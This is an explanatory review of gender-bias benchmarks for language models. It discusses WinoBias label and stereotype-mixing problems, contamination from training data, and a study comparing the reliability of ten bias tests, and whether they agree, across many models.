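Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined samples from four bias tests for unclear assumptions and errors. They found that only 22% of the WinoBias Type 1 pairs and 38% of the Type 2 pairs were free of problems, compared with 58% for Winogender. Ignoring basic errors, such as bad grammar and wrong labels, raised the WinoBias figures only to 28% and 48%.

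Some of these problems affect accuracy without affecting the gap. In one sentence, a supervisor berates an accountant for "his poor behavior", and the official answer is the supervisor, although most readers would choose the accountant. WinoBias counts supervisors as male-typed and accountants as female-typed. Suppose a system links "his" to the supervisor and "her" to the accountant. Under the official label, it gets the pro-stereotypical "his" version right and the anti-stereotypical "her" version wrong. Correcting the label makes "her" the pro-stereotypical version, but the system still gets the pro-stereotypical version right and the other wrong, so the sentence contributes the same amount to the gap.

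Some test sentences also mix stereotypes, which is a more serious problem. In one, a laborer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger. A system may respond to the association of men with strength as well as with manual work, so the gap between its results on the two versions doesn't measure occupational bias alone.

The labels also depend on US labour statistics from 2017, while systems learn from text. Rudinger and colleagues report that 38.5% of US managers were women, but only about 5% of the mentions of managers in a large collection of web news were female. The rule-based system's bias correlated at 0.87 with gender counts from text and at 0.55 with the labour statistics. This difference matters most for occupations in which about half the workers are women, such as editing, which WinoBias labels as female-typed. If most texts describe editors as men, a system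 that follows the texts will link "he" to the editor, and its bias will reduce the measured gap. Kotek and colleagues instead chose occupations by perceived gender, because they expected training data to match perceptions more closely than labour statistics.

WinoBias also weights all 40 occupations equally, which makes the test well controlled but unlike the US workforce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) that teachers make up 6.9% of the workforce in these occupations but 2.5% of the test. A developer therefore can't infer from a 10-point gap on WinoBias how often users will encounter errors.

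Current models may have been trained on the test sentences. Kotek and colleagues avoided WinoBias in 2023 because they suspected it was in training data, and Zhang and colleagues share this concern. A model that had memorised the answers would get both versions of a sentence right and show no gap, whatever associations remained in its representations. An intrinsic score could then accurately indicate strong bias while the coreference test showed none. Neither study shows that this has happened with a particular model.

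### Ten tests on ten models

Guey and colleagues compared WinoBias with other extrinsic tests. They built short versions of ten tests, with 12 to 40 items each, and ran them on ten large language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large. They converted all the results to a common scale, on which a positive value means the model favoured men or followed the stereotype.

Two tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, were of little use because the models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". The other eight all detected occupational gender bias:

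| Test | What the model does | Mean size of bias | Mean direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an invented person | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Chooses between equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Judges pairs of mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Resolves a pronoun | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey on work | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
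| Reference Letters | Writes a letter | 0.14 | −0.04 | negative |
| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | negative |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions | 0.04 | 0.00 | negative |

To estimate reliability, Guey and colleagues divided each test's items into two halves and computed the correlation r between the models' scores on the two halves. A whole test is more reliable than half of it, so they applied the Spearman–Brown correction:

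reliability of the whole test = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

WinoBias has a reliability of 0.57, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 between the halves. This is the highest reliability of the ten, but it is very uncertain. The interval for Hiring, which has almost the same reliability, runs from −0.54 to 0.97. A single model can also strongly affect an estimate. Mistral Large scored 0.83 on WinoBias, while the other nine models scored between 0 and 0.45.

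The reliability of 0.57 is for a test of at most 40 items, so it doesn't apply to the full WinoBias test, which has 3,160 sentences. By the general form of the same formula, tripling the number of similar items would raise reliability to about 0.80. The gain from using the full test is hard to predict because its sentences reuse the same occupations and templates, but the choice of sentences should add less noise to the studies that used it.

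Guey and colleagues then checked whether the eight tests ranked the models in the same order. They left out Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to choose between the job candidates. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical, was 0.07, below the average of about 0.12 for eight random rankings of nine models. In 83% of random shuffles, the rankings agreed at least as well as the real ones (p = 0.83). With so few models, W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

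Noise alone could explain much of this. By Spearman's formula, the correlation between WinoBias and BiasLab could be at most 0.25 even if they measured exactly the same bias.

### Six weaker models

Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, to find out whether the original ten were too similar to rank. If similarity was the only problem, a wider range of models should make each test more reliable and make the rankings agree.

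Reliability improved for some tests, rising from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. But the rankings from the six tests run on all sixteen models still didn't agree (W = 0.13). Nor did their rankings of the six weaker models alone (W = 0.11, p = 0.68), and only two of the six tests showed more bias overall in the weaker group. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things, though they don't regard these results as proof.

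The control supports that conclusion less than it may seem, because tests this noisy would likely show low agreement even if they all measured one bias. Even with sixteen models, under the formula, the correlation between BiasLab and OpinionQA could be at most about 0.17, and Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval still had negative reliability. Guey and colleagues also didn't run WinoBias or Hiring, the two most reliable tests, on the weaker models.

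### Opposite directions on different tasks

The direction of the bias is better evidence that the tests measure different things. The models favoured men or followed the stereotype when they described people or resolved pronouns, but favoured women when they chose a candidate. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 0.33 on WinoBias and −0.48 on Hiring. Noise probably doesn't explain the difference, because the average direction for Marked Personas, WinoBias, Hiring and BiasLab stayed the same in at least 95% of random resamples of the items.

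The test's format may not be the only cause. Guey and colleagues developed both tests whose results clearly favour women, Hiring and BiasLab. They found a similar split for social class, where the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions but still described people in mildly stereotypical ways. They did not find this split for age.

Two tests can lean in opposite directions on average and still be correlated. From the published scores of the nine models, we can calculate a Pearson's r of about 0.54 between WinoBias and Hiring, so models that leaned more towards men on WinoBias tended to lean less towards women in hiring. If we compare only the size of the bias, r is −0.59, so the models with more bias on one test tended to have less on the other. Neither value is significant with nine models, but whether the tests agree can depend on how "more biased" is defined.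 Agreement among all eight tests also rises when the scores keep their signs, to W = 0.21 (p = 0.09). Guey and colleagues attribute this to a shared tendency to favour one gender, not to agreement about which model is most biased. If that tendency is real, a signed intrinsic score such as WEAT might predict it.

It still couldn't show that a model is unbiased on both tasks. If Gemini's WinoBias score fell to zero because the model now favoured men less on every task, its hiring decisions would favour women even more. A developer would have to decide which task matters before asking whether an intrinsic score predicts bias on that task.

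The coreference studies mostly avoided this problem by using WinoBias throughout, so disagreement between hiring tests and pronoun tests can't explain the weak correlations they found. But coreference bias may also be more than one quantity. In Dawkins's experiments, the gaps on WinoBias and SoWinoBias were almost unrelated across ten systems, and Gautam and colleagues found different biases for "she" and "her". A score that predicts one of these biases well may fail to predict another, even without measurement noise.
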